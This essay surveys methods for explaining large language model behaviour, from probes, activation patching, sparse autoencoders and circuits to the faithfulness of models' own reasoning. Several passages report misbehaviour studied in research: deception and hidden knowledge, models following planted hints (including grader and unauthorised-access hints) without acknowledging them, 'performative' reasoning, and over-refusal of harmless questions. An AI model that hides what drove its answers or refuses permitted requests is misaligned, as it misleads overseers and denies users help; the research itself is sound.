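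In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey that they updated in 2026, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. They write that, traditionally, a model was interpretable if people could understand its inner workings without further processing, and explainability meant using secondary methods on models too complex for that. They adapt this distinction to language models by using "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of a model's inner workings and "local explainability" for the study of its predictions. Lee and colleagues use "interpretation" for both.

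Calderon and Reichart give the most careful definition in this group. They define explaining as extracting insights into "a mechanism" of the system and communicating them to stakeholders in understandable terms. A mechanism can be the whole path from input to output or a single component, so the definition covers both computations and behaviour, but an explanation need not address both. It must, however, include both extraction and communication. For example, calculating SHAP scores for the words in a prompt is extraction, and showing a doctor those scores in a chart, with guidance on how to read it, is communication.

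Calderon and Reichart accept extraction alone as an interpretability method, because it is sometimes all a person needs. A regulator may only want to know whether a model performs significantly worse for one group of people than for another, which doesn't require knowing the cause of any decision. On Lee and colleagues' wording, this regulator has perhaps recognised a behaviour but not explained it. Calderon and Reichart also found that researchers outside language processing rarely use explanations of a model's internal components, so a definition about behaviour is closer to what those researchers do.

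### Local and global explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim already distinguished local from global interpretability. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a bank rejected a loan application. Global interpretability means knowing which patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. They suggested that a person who wants a justification needs the local kind, while a scientist or someone looking for bias may need the global kind.

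Surveys of language models kept the terms "local" and "global" but changed what they cover. Singh and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers a single generation and global if it covers the whole model. They use "global" and "mechanistic" almost as synonyms, as do Atakishiyev and colleagues. This conflates how many cases an explanation covers with whether it draws on the model's internals. Calderon and Reichart sort methods by each question separately, which works better. They class diagnostic sets, collections of test prompts that each check for some ability or fault, as global, although such tests compare only inputs with outputs. An explanation can also be both local and mechanistic, as when a researcher traces a single word choice through a model's components.

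"Local" has a further ambiguity that did not arise for the loan model. Singh and colleagues mean a whole generation, which could be an essay. Atakishiyev and colleagues give a formal definition in which the output is much smaller. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the prompt, and $f(x)$ the single most probable next token. A local explanation is a simpler function $g$ that imitates $f$ on prompts similar to $x$. The researcher picks the $g$ that minimises

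$$L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of similar prompts, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model on them, $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. Taken literally, the definition would require 600 such explanations for an answer of 600 tokens. It also doesn't capture any change that leaves the same token most probable. If the probability of "mat" fell from 0.41 to 0.21 and no other token overtook it, $f(x)$ would not change.

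The word "behaviour" needs a fixed meaning whenever it is used, because it can refer to one token, one whole response, or a tendency across many prompts. Lee and colleagues don't specify which they mean by "behaviors", and their four safety concerns involve more than one of these senses. A single response can contain a hallucination or leak a phone number, but bias usually shows up only across many responses, such as a thousand stories about nurses in which no nurse is male.

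### One token

In an invented example, a model is given the text "The restaurant was expensive but the food was" and assigns a probability of 0.40 to "good" as the next token and 0.10 to "bad". A researcher suspects that "but" makes "good" the more likely of the two, so she deletes it and runs the model again. The probability of "good" falls to 0.15 and that of "bad" rises to 0.30.

To put the effect into one number, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with and without the word, and subtracts:

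$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.15}{0.30} = 1.39 - (-0.69) = 2.08$$

"Good" was four times as likely as "bad" with "but" in the prompt, and half as likely without it. The word therefore multiplied the odds by eight, the natural logarithm of which is 2.08. This is a contrastive explanation, one that explains why the model gave a higher probability to one token than to a named alternative.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of alternative. If "excellent" had a probability of 0.08 with "but" and 0.03 without it, "good" would be five times as likely as "excellent" in both cases, so "but" would have no effect on that contrast. "But" would still explain why "good" was more likely than "bad", though not why it was more likely than "excellent".

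The result also depends on what the researcher puts in the word's place. Deleting "but" leaves the ungrammatical "The restaurant was expensive the food was". If the researcher replaces it with "and" instead, and the model gives "good" 0.25 and "bad" 0.20, the log ratio is 0.22 and the effect of "but" falls to 1.16. Neither figure is the true one, because deletion compares "but" with a grammatical mistake, while using "and" compares it with another conjunction. The second comparison is probably closer to what most people want to know.

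Zhao and colleagues call this method leave-one-out and describe several weaknesses. In one case they reproduce, a model became more confident in its answer after researchers had shortened the question, although the answer no longer made sense to a human reader. The method also treats the words as independent, which they rarely are. After "The restaurant was lovely but the food was", the word "but" would probably push the model towards "bad". So the explanation "the word 'but' favours 'good'" is correct for one prompt and wrong for another. "The word 'but' signals a contrast with the opinion before it" would cover both prompts, but the researcher can't get that explanation from a single prompt.

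### A whole response

A model's probability of writing a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated after the model has read the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose that the model finishes the restaurant sentence with "good but bland". Writers tend to avoid using "but" twice in one sentence, so a model that learned from their text might avoid it too. With more invented numbers:

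| Token in the response | Probability with "but" in the prompt | Probability without it | Change in log probability due to "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.98 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| bland | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.41 |

The word "but" in the prompt made "good", the first token of this response, much more likely and the response as a whole less likely. A researcher who used "but" to explain "good" and assumed that the explanation covered the rest of the response would get the direction of the effect wrong. The table also shows that "but" had no effect on "bland", the token that expresses most of the complaint.

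The sum is limited to one exact string. "Tasty but bland" means nearly the same as "good but bland" but has a separate probability. When people ask why a model lied or gave dangerous advice, they are usually asking about the content rather than the wording, and there may be thousands of ways to word a lie. A researcher could group responses that share a meaning and study the probability of the whole group, but someone would have to decide which responses belong in it.

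### A tendency across many prompts

A tendency is a pattern in what a model does over a set of prompts, so a researcher measures it as a rate. For example, a researcher might give a model 100 harmless questions, 40 of which contain the word "kill", as in "How do I kill a frozen program?" The model refuses to answer 20 of the 40 questions with "kill" and 4 of the other 60, so its overall refusal rate is 24%. When the researcher replaces "kill" with "stop", the model refuses only 6 of the 40, all of which it had refused before, and the overall rate drops to 10%.

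"The model is oversensitive to the word 'kill'" is a good explanation of the tendency, because it accounts for 14 of the 24 refusals and a developer could act on it, but it explains some individual refusals badly. If one of the 6 remaining questions was "How do I kill mould with bleach?", the model refused it with either verb, so something else must have caused that refusal, perhaps the mention of bleach.

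Explaining single tokens would help even less. A refusal might begin "I can't help with that", and a useful answer might begin "I'd close the program from the task manager". Both start with the token "I", so even a perfect explanation of that token would not explain the refusal.

An explanation of a tendency is useful because it leaves out most of the individual cases. Responses are made of token choices and tendencies are made of responses, so someone who explained every token would in a sense have explained everything, just as someone who did all the model's arithmetic by hand would have accounted for every output. But they still might not notice that the refused questions had a word in common.

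A rate also depends on the choice of prompts. If the 100 questions were a random sample of what users ask, the true refusal rate for harmless questions would probably lie between 16% and 32%. If the researcher picked them because they sounded alarming, the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Räuker and colleagues argue more generally that any method relying on a dataset can only characterise how a model behaves on similar data. They give the example of offensive language, where no dataset contains every type of offensive sentence and nobody can write a rule that identifies them all.

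### Same behaviour, different computation

Two models may behave alike and still work differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a model that solves a small sum step by step: start with 10 apples, eat 3, collect 5 more, and end up with 12. They point out that nobody can tell from the text whether the model did the subtraction and addition or matched the question to similar ones in its training data. A model of either type could write the same steps and the same answer.

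Whether two models with identical outputs need different interpretations depends partly on the definition. For Räuker and colleagues they clearly do, because the computations differ. For anyone who only wants to predict outputs, one account might serve for both models. The equation that Barbiero and colleagues proposed compares only a model's translated outputs with a user's own conclusions, so the two models are equally interpretable by that standard. Lee and colleagues' phrase "explaining LLM behaviors" could support either answer. If explaining means giving the cause, the two models need different explanations of the same behaviour, because "it added the numbers" is true of only one of them.

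The causal reading also seems better to me than the predictive one because, in practice, "the same behaviour" nearly always means the same on the prompts that somebody tried. If the problem has 47 apples instead of 10, the model that does arithmetic should answer 49, while the one that matches patterns may fail. A researcher who knew how each model worked could predict this difference before testing it. If two models gave identical outputs for every possible prompt, the case for separate interpretations would be weaker, although the models might still diverge if a developer trained both further.

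Räuker and colleagues raise a more worrying version of the problem, deception, which they define as passing on false or incomplete information when the system is capable of passing on the truth. They argue that, by definition, nobody can identify this just by watching the system in use. A related problem is latent knowledge, which a system has but shows no sign of having. Their example is a language model that repeats the misconception that bats are blind even though it has the correct information.

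A model that has learned that bats can see may still write "bats are blind", and its replies would look the same as those of a model that never learned this fact. A developer could correct the second model by training it on accurate text about bats. The first model already has the fact, so more such text might not help, and the developer would need to find out why the model doesn't use it.

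## Recognising a behaviour and explaining it

Lee and colleagues don't say what recognising a behaviour adds to explaining it. As in the earlier example of a model that feigned ignorance, recognising could mean noticing that a behaviour is happening or about to happen, or identifying what the model represents.

Recognising a behaviour and explaining it can each happen without the other. A reader who looks up a date from a model's answer and finds it wrong has recognised a hallucination without learning anything about the model's internals. A researcher may find a pattern in the hidden states that appears whenever a prompt contains an unfamiliar name, but may still not know which answers are false, because the model sometimes guesses correctly. Lee and colleagues seem to have both in mind. They present probing as a way to find out whether hidden states encode concepts such as harmfulness,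 and they count a probe as successful when it detects hallucinations or jailbreaks.

The definition is also unclear about whether a method must both recognise and explain a behaviour, or only do one of the two. If it must do both, many of the probes in the survey don't qualify, because a probe's score doesn't explain why the model did anything. If one is enough, any accurate detector counts as an interpretation, even one that uses no information from the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's false answers from its correct ones. For the most common kind of false answer, they could do this fairly well just by counting views of the Wikipedia page for the person or thing in the question, which hardly anyone would call interpreting a language model. The count had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking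 a random false answer above a random correct one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lee and colleagues probably meant something in between. Hospitals diagnose and treat disease, but an X-ray machine only helps with diagnosis. Similarly, the field of interpretation could consist of both recognising and explaining behaviour, with some methods contributing to only one of them. On this reading, a probe belongs in the survey if it helps someone understand the model, and the page-view count does not belong because it doesn't involve examining the model.

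### Probes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing them. They did it in four steps:

1. They gave models thousands of questions that call for long answers full of specific details.
2. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not.
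3. They recorded the hidden state $h$ of each token at a layer close to the output.
4. They trained a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score below comes out near 1 for tokens in invented details and near 0 for the rest.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

With a toy hidden state of [1.26, 0.74], weights of [2, −1] and a constant of −1, the sum in the exponent is $2.52 - 0.74 - 1 = 0.78$, which gives a score of about 0.69.

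On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best alternative, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine details, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones. The labels also contain mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

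A second version reached 0.90 by also training small additions to the model's weights. It is not strictly post-hoc, because the additions can change what the model writes.

This probe detects the behaviour well. But as with any probe, the property it detects may not affect the model's answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves all the internal values. In the corrupt run, it processes a changed prompt that lacks the information of interest. In the patch run, the researcher copies one component's value from one of these runs into the other and lets the rest of the computation continue. The component was necessary if putting its corrupt value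 into the clean run spoils the answer, and sufficient if putting its clean value into the corrupt run restores the answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied the method to two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The first step goes from the tower to France, and the second from France to Paris. Yavuz ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the first step alone and copied the values of 12 neurons into its run on the full question. A neuron here is a single number inside the small network in one of the model's layers. In 10 of 11 questions, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. It produced "France" instead of "Paris" and, in a question about *The Lion King*, "Simba" instead of "Scar". Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect.

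The choice of replacement value can change what a researcher concludes. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a smaller model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was, so they probably supplied a constant that the model needed to answer at all. From the zeroing result alone, a researcher might have concluded that they stored the answers.

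The two-step result has a milder form of the same problem. Copying in values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model rather than from introducing "France".

Researchers have to choose a behaviour before they can use activation patching, so the method doesn't help them recognise one. It helps them explain the behaviour by showing which parts of the model an output depends on, but they still have to work out what those parts do.

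### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, this happens because models represent more features than they have neurons, and so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of features from a long list, using only a few at a time:

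$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a fixed pattern of numbers and each $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training typically minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_j a_j f_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features.

Suppose the list contains the patterns [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.87, 0.5], and the hidden state is [1.26, 0.74] again. The first two patterns together would reproduce it exactly. The third pattern alone, at a strength of 1.45, gives about [1.26, 0.73], which is nearly right and uses one feature instead of two. A researcher would then collect texts in which that feature is active and try to name what they have in common.

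*HalluSAE* (2026) uses such features to detect hallucinations. The method ranks features by the average size of their effect on the output, keeps the highest-ranked, and trains a classifier on them with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. A person can then see which features contributed to a warning. This list is more informative than a probe's single score, but it explains why the classifier gave a warning and may not explain why the model made a false statement.

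A sparse autoencoder mainly helps identify candidates for what a model represents. Gao and colleagues point out that it only approximates the hidden state. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that a feature may help reconstruct a hidden state without causing anything. They work for Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models and so has a reason to criticise post-hoc methods, but the objection is fair, and answering it requires an intervention.

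### Circuits

A circuit is a graph of the components and connections that a model needs for some task. One automated method for finding circuits, ACDC, starts with every connection in the model and repeatedly removes the one that affects the output least, as measured by activation patching, leaving a small set of connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to write D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, and compared two ways of testing whether a circuit does the task. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit. The lenient test, which they say most studies use, keeps every connection that leaves any component in the circuit. The lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a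 circuit can appear to account for the whole task because the test includes connections outside the circuit.

Circuits come closest of the four methods to explaining a behaviour. A circuit graph shows where the computation happens, but someone still has to work out what each part does.

| Method | Notices the behaviour? | Identifies what the model represents? | Explains the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
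| Probe | Yes | Shows only that a property is readable | No |
| Activation patching | No | Only with well-chosen controls | Partly, by showing which parts the output depends on |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only with a classifier added | Proposes candidates | Not without interventions |
| Circuit | No | Not until someone interprets the parts | Partly, by showing which connections are enough for the task |

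### What makes an account an explanation

Whether any of these methods explains a behaviour depends on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the *deductive* account, which Carl Hempel made famous, we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the facts of the case. For example, a researcher might say that a false answer about a person was to be expected because the model usually gives false answers about people whose Wikipedia pages are little read, and this person's page is little read.

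The standard objection is that what predicts an event often doesn't cause it. A forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Likewise, if thousands of people opened the little-read page tomorrow, a model that had finished training would still give the same false answer.

On the *counterfactual* account, explaining a result means stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in a refused question can provide this type of explanation, as can copying the activations of 12 neurons from one run to another. These explanations can be shallow, since "the model would not have lied if nobody had asked it anything" also qualifies. They can also miss a real cause when other components take over from the one the researcher switched off.

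A *mechanistic* explanation describes the parts of a system and how they work together to produce its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of such explanations, which it says must be falsifiable. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), warns that accumulating observations without looking for general laws tends towards description. For example, a developer could have an accurate catalogue of ten thousand named features and still be unable to say why the model refused a harmless question.

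The counterfactual account seems the best minimum standard for the definition under study. Under the deductive account, an accurate detector would count as an explanation, so "recognising" and "explaining" would mean the same thing. The mechanistic account would exclude changing words in a prompt, which Lee and colleagues include. The counterfactual account distinguishes recognising a behaviour from explaining it and still covers most of the methods in the survey.

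### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can have the right form and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties of explanations that researchers had been conflating. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model produced its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

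Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. The component is trained on human-written justifications, so it learns to produce what a person would find convincing, but nothing in its training requires the text to reflect how the system made the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it, because people will act on it with confidence. This problem is especially serious for models that explain their own answers.

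*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people judge plausibility by comparing the model's steps with the steps they think it should have taken. This makes plausibility a poor guide when a model has gone wrong. Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. It may have had no information about where he was born, or it may have learned a very strong link between Obama and Chicago and used it where it didn't apply. Both explanations sound reasonable, and we can decide between them only by experimenting on the model.

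Lee and colleagues' definition requires faithfulness only if the word "explaining" implies it. On the counterfactual account, explaining a behaviour requires at least some faithfulness, because a claim about what would change the model's output is either true or false.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Faithfulness seems to assume that there is one true account for an explanation to match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could compute this as "at least one input is 1, and not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't".

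In the first of two searches, they removed parts of the network in every possible combination, kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for a logical operation that matched the values of each neuron in it. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect. They tested just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

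Most of these explanations conflict, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model refusing harmless questions. It is less satisfactory for a regulator who asks how a decision came about, because two companies could give contradictory answers and have both accepted.

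Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, so another reply, to prefer the simplest explanation, does not settle the choice here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) agrees that simplicity and similar virtues can leave several candidates, and adds that someone who believes a network actually implements one particular algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

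*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows why a stricter test might help. It proves that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match any algorithm perfectly to any network if they may use arbitrarily complex translations between the two. In its experiments, near-perfect matches appeared even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only simple translations avoids this result, but researchers then have to assume that the model stores its information in a correspondingly simple form.

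The most hopeful reply is that the different explanations are one explanation in different forms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their copying circuits from texts with common words and texts with rare words. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also worked for other words. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, because it found them in small models that the team had trained to follow two distinct rules.

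Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite. The study kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task fixed and varied the analyst's choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published software. A fixed rule turned each of 7,561 circuits into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. Among circuits of the same size, the statements still disagreed about location 27% of the time. The circuits also behaved differently, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

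Both results can be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input and kept the method, while Mahale varied the method. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so some of them may be fragments rather than rival explanations. Even so, his result weakens the case for relying on a single circuit from a single analysis.

Yavuz studied the same problem using ordinary questions and somewhat larger models. Across three models, copying 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been surer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Such redundancy is less troubling than the XOR results, where incompatible algorithms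 for the same neurons can't be combined into a single correct explanation. Redundant subsets can be, just as "either switch is enough" correctly explains a light that either of two switches turns on.

### An accurate detector that nobody understands

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes with AUCs of at least 0.997 on one set of questions and between 0.90 and 0.93 on the hardest set it used. These scores may not mean that the probes have found a signal for falsehood in the model, because some earlier truth probes turned out to track something else. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compares this kind of probing to the polygraph. It describes one probe that tracked something closer to "true and contains no negation", and another that had learned to pick out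 negated sentences.

Cheang and colleagues directly tested what such probes detect. They asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions, of which it answered 3,506 correctly. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject of each question, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed 1,406 false answers as products of a learned association because these depended on the subject at least as strongly as correct answers did on average. A typical example would be the answer that Obama was born in Chicago. The other 7,381 false answers depended less on the subject, as when a model names a city for someone it has hardly encountered.

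Probes separated the second group from correct answers with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUCs for answers from learned associations were only 0.58 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. The way they sorted the answers guaranteed some of the similarity between correct answers and false associations, but interventions on other parts of the model showed the same pattern. They tested short factual completions, so their conclusion may not apply to the long answers that Obeso and colleagues studied.

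A probe can work without access to the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from the hidden states of a second model that reads the finished response, with an AUC of 0.89. Response length alone gives an AUC of 0.66, but the probe's score drops by only 0.01 when responses of similar length are compared, so it relies mainly on something other than length. But the training and test data were labelled using the same convention, so we can't tell from a good test score whether the probe tracks unsupported claims or the labellers' habits.

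Obeso and colleagues similarly found that a probe on one model usually did nearly as well on other models' text, and they take this as a sign that the probe captures general features of factuality. Another possibility is that the probed model has enough general knowledge to register certain claims as doubtful when it reads them. The probe's output would then be evidence about the text and the model reading it, but very little evidence about why the model that wrote the text made the mistake.

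In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between hidden states before false answers and before correct ones, then added it to the hidden state or subtracted it, at various strengths. Across seven models, this corrected none of the false answers. The probes might have found a symptom of false answers rather than a cause. But the probes were weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position. Changing the hidden state this way also can't make a model produce an answer it never learned.

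A hallucination probe recognises a behaviour in the sense of detecting it. Nobody has shown that it identifies a representation of falsehood, and it doesn't explain the false answer. The probe is therefore not an interpretation if the definition requires every method to both recognise and explain behaviour. If recognising and explaining are instead aims of the field as a whole, the probe is a useful starting point, because researchers can use it to choose which outputs to investigate.

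Developers who don't know what a probe picks up can also misjudge where it fails. In Cheang and colleagues' data, false answers from learned associations made up about 1% of answers on the least popular subjects and 14% on the most popular. A developer who trusted the probe because of its overall score would therefore miss errors mostly on popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

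## When the model explains itself

When a language model explains its own behaviour, the explanation is already in human-understandable terms because the model writes it in ordinary language. A researcher who has found a circuit or a feature still has to describe it in words. But the model's explanation may be false, and a reader can't always tell this from the text alone.

Lee and colleagues include both a model's written reasoning and its assessments of its finished response, for example when it splits the response into factual claims and checks each one. Researchers also ask models to report on their own internal states. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether models can do this.

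### Reasoning, justifications and reports

A model that predicts heart disease from a patient's record may first write out some reasoning about the patient's age and chest pain. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It becomes part of the model's input and can help cause the answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer.

If a doctor asks for reasons after the model has made a prediction, the model writes a *justification*. The justification can't have caused the prediction, but it may still be correct, just as a driver can correctly say why she braked a minute ago.

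The doctor might also ask whether the model was unsure. The model's reply is a *report on an internal state*, and whether it is true depends on the model's hidden states when it made the prediction.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations "questionably faithful" in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model has no access to the process that generates its output, so it writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer being explained. Models also tend to agree with their users, which favours explanations that users already find convincing. The claim about access is the most important, and researchers can test it.

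### Does the model mention a planted hint?

The best-known test of a chain of thought is to plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and others used this test in 2023 and found that models followed misleading cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models this way with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

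Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint, for instance, was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B.
3. Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, other language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

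Hints consisting of added text changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often.

Young also scored the same cases in a second way, with a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models for the cases that the search missed. The two methods often disagreed:

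| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
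| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor hint probably comes from what each method counts. The keyword search accepts any chain of thought that mentions what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write that a professor favours B, then give a chemical argument for B as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. A reader would learn from this that the hint was there, but not why the answer changed, so the stricter standard is better for explanations.

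DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that the judges used different criteria. A percentage from a hint test is therefore not a fixed property of a model. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

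Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and about 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information. A simpler explanation may be that the answers were short, since the prompt asked only for a choice between four options.

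When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its account leaves out a cause of the answer, but an account that mentions the hint may still be wrong elsewhere. The test also depends on models being easy to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that stronger models follow such hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Young's models still followed the hints often enough to study, in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

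### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Researchers can also change the chain of thought. Suppose a model is solving the earlier apple problem, 10 − 3 + 5. It writes "10 − 3 = 7", and a researcher changes the 7 to a 6 before letting it continue. If the model answers 11, it used the written step. If it still answers 12, either it didn't need the step or it corrected the mistake. Lanham and others tried several such changes on Claude models, including cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors. Young reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

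In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B during the chain of thought, and compared these with a monitor that read only the text. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than the monitor. The models kept writing as if they were still working it out, which the researchers call "performative" reasoning. They found more genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on the easier set and up to 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

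Passages of backtracking or sudden insight appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large shift, so those passages were not just for show. Performative reasoning can still be correct. A teacher who remembers the answer to a problem can write out a correct solution, but her students can't learn from it how she got the answer that day.

### Does the account help to predict the model?

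Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is close to the counterfactual standard for explanations, because an explanation that attributes a model's diagnosis to the patient's age implies something about the diagnosis the model would give if the patient were younger.

They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, which differed in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

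$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with overall scores between 11% and 37%. The scores were limited partly because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6%.

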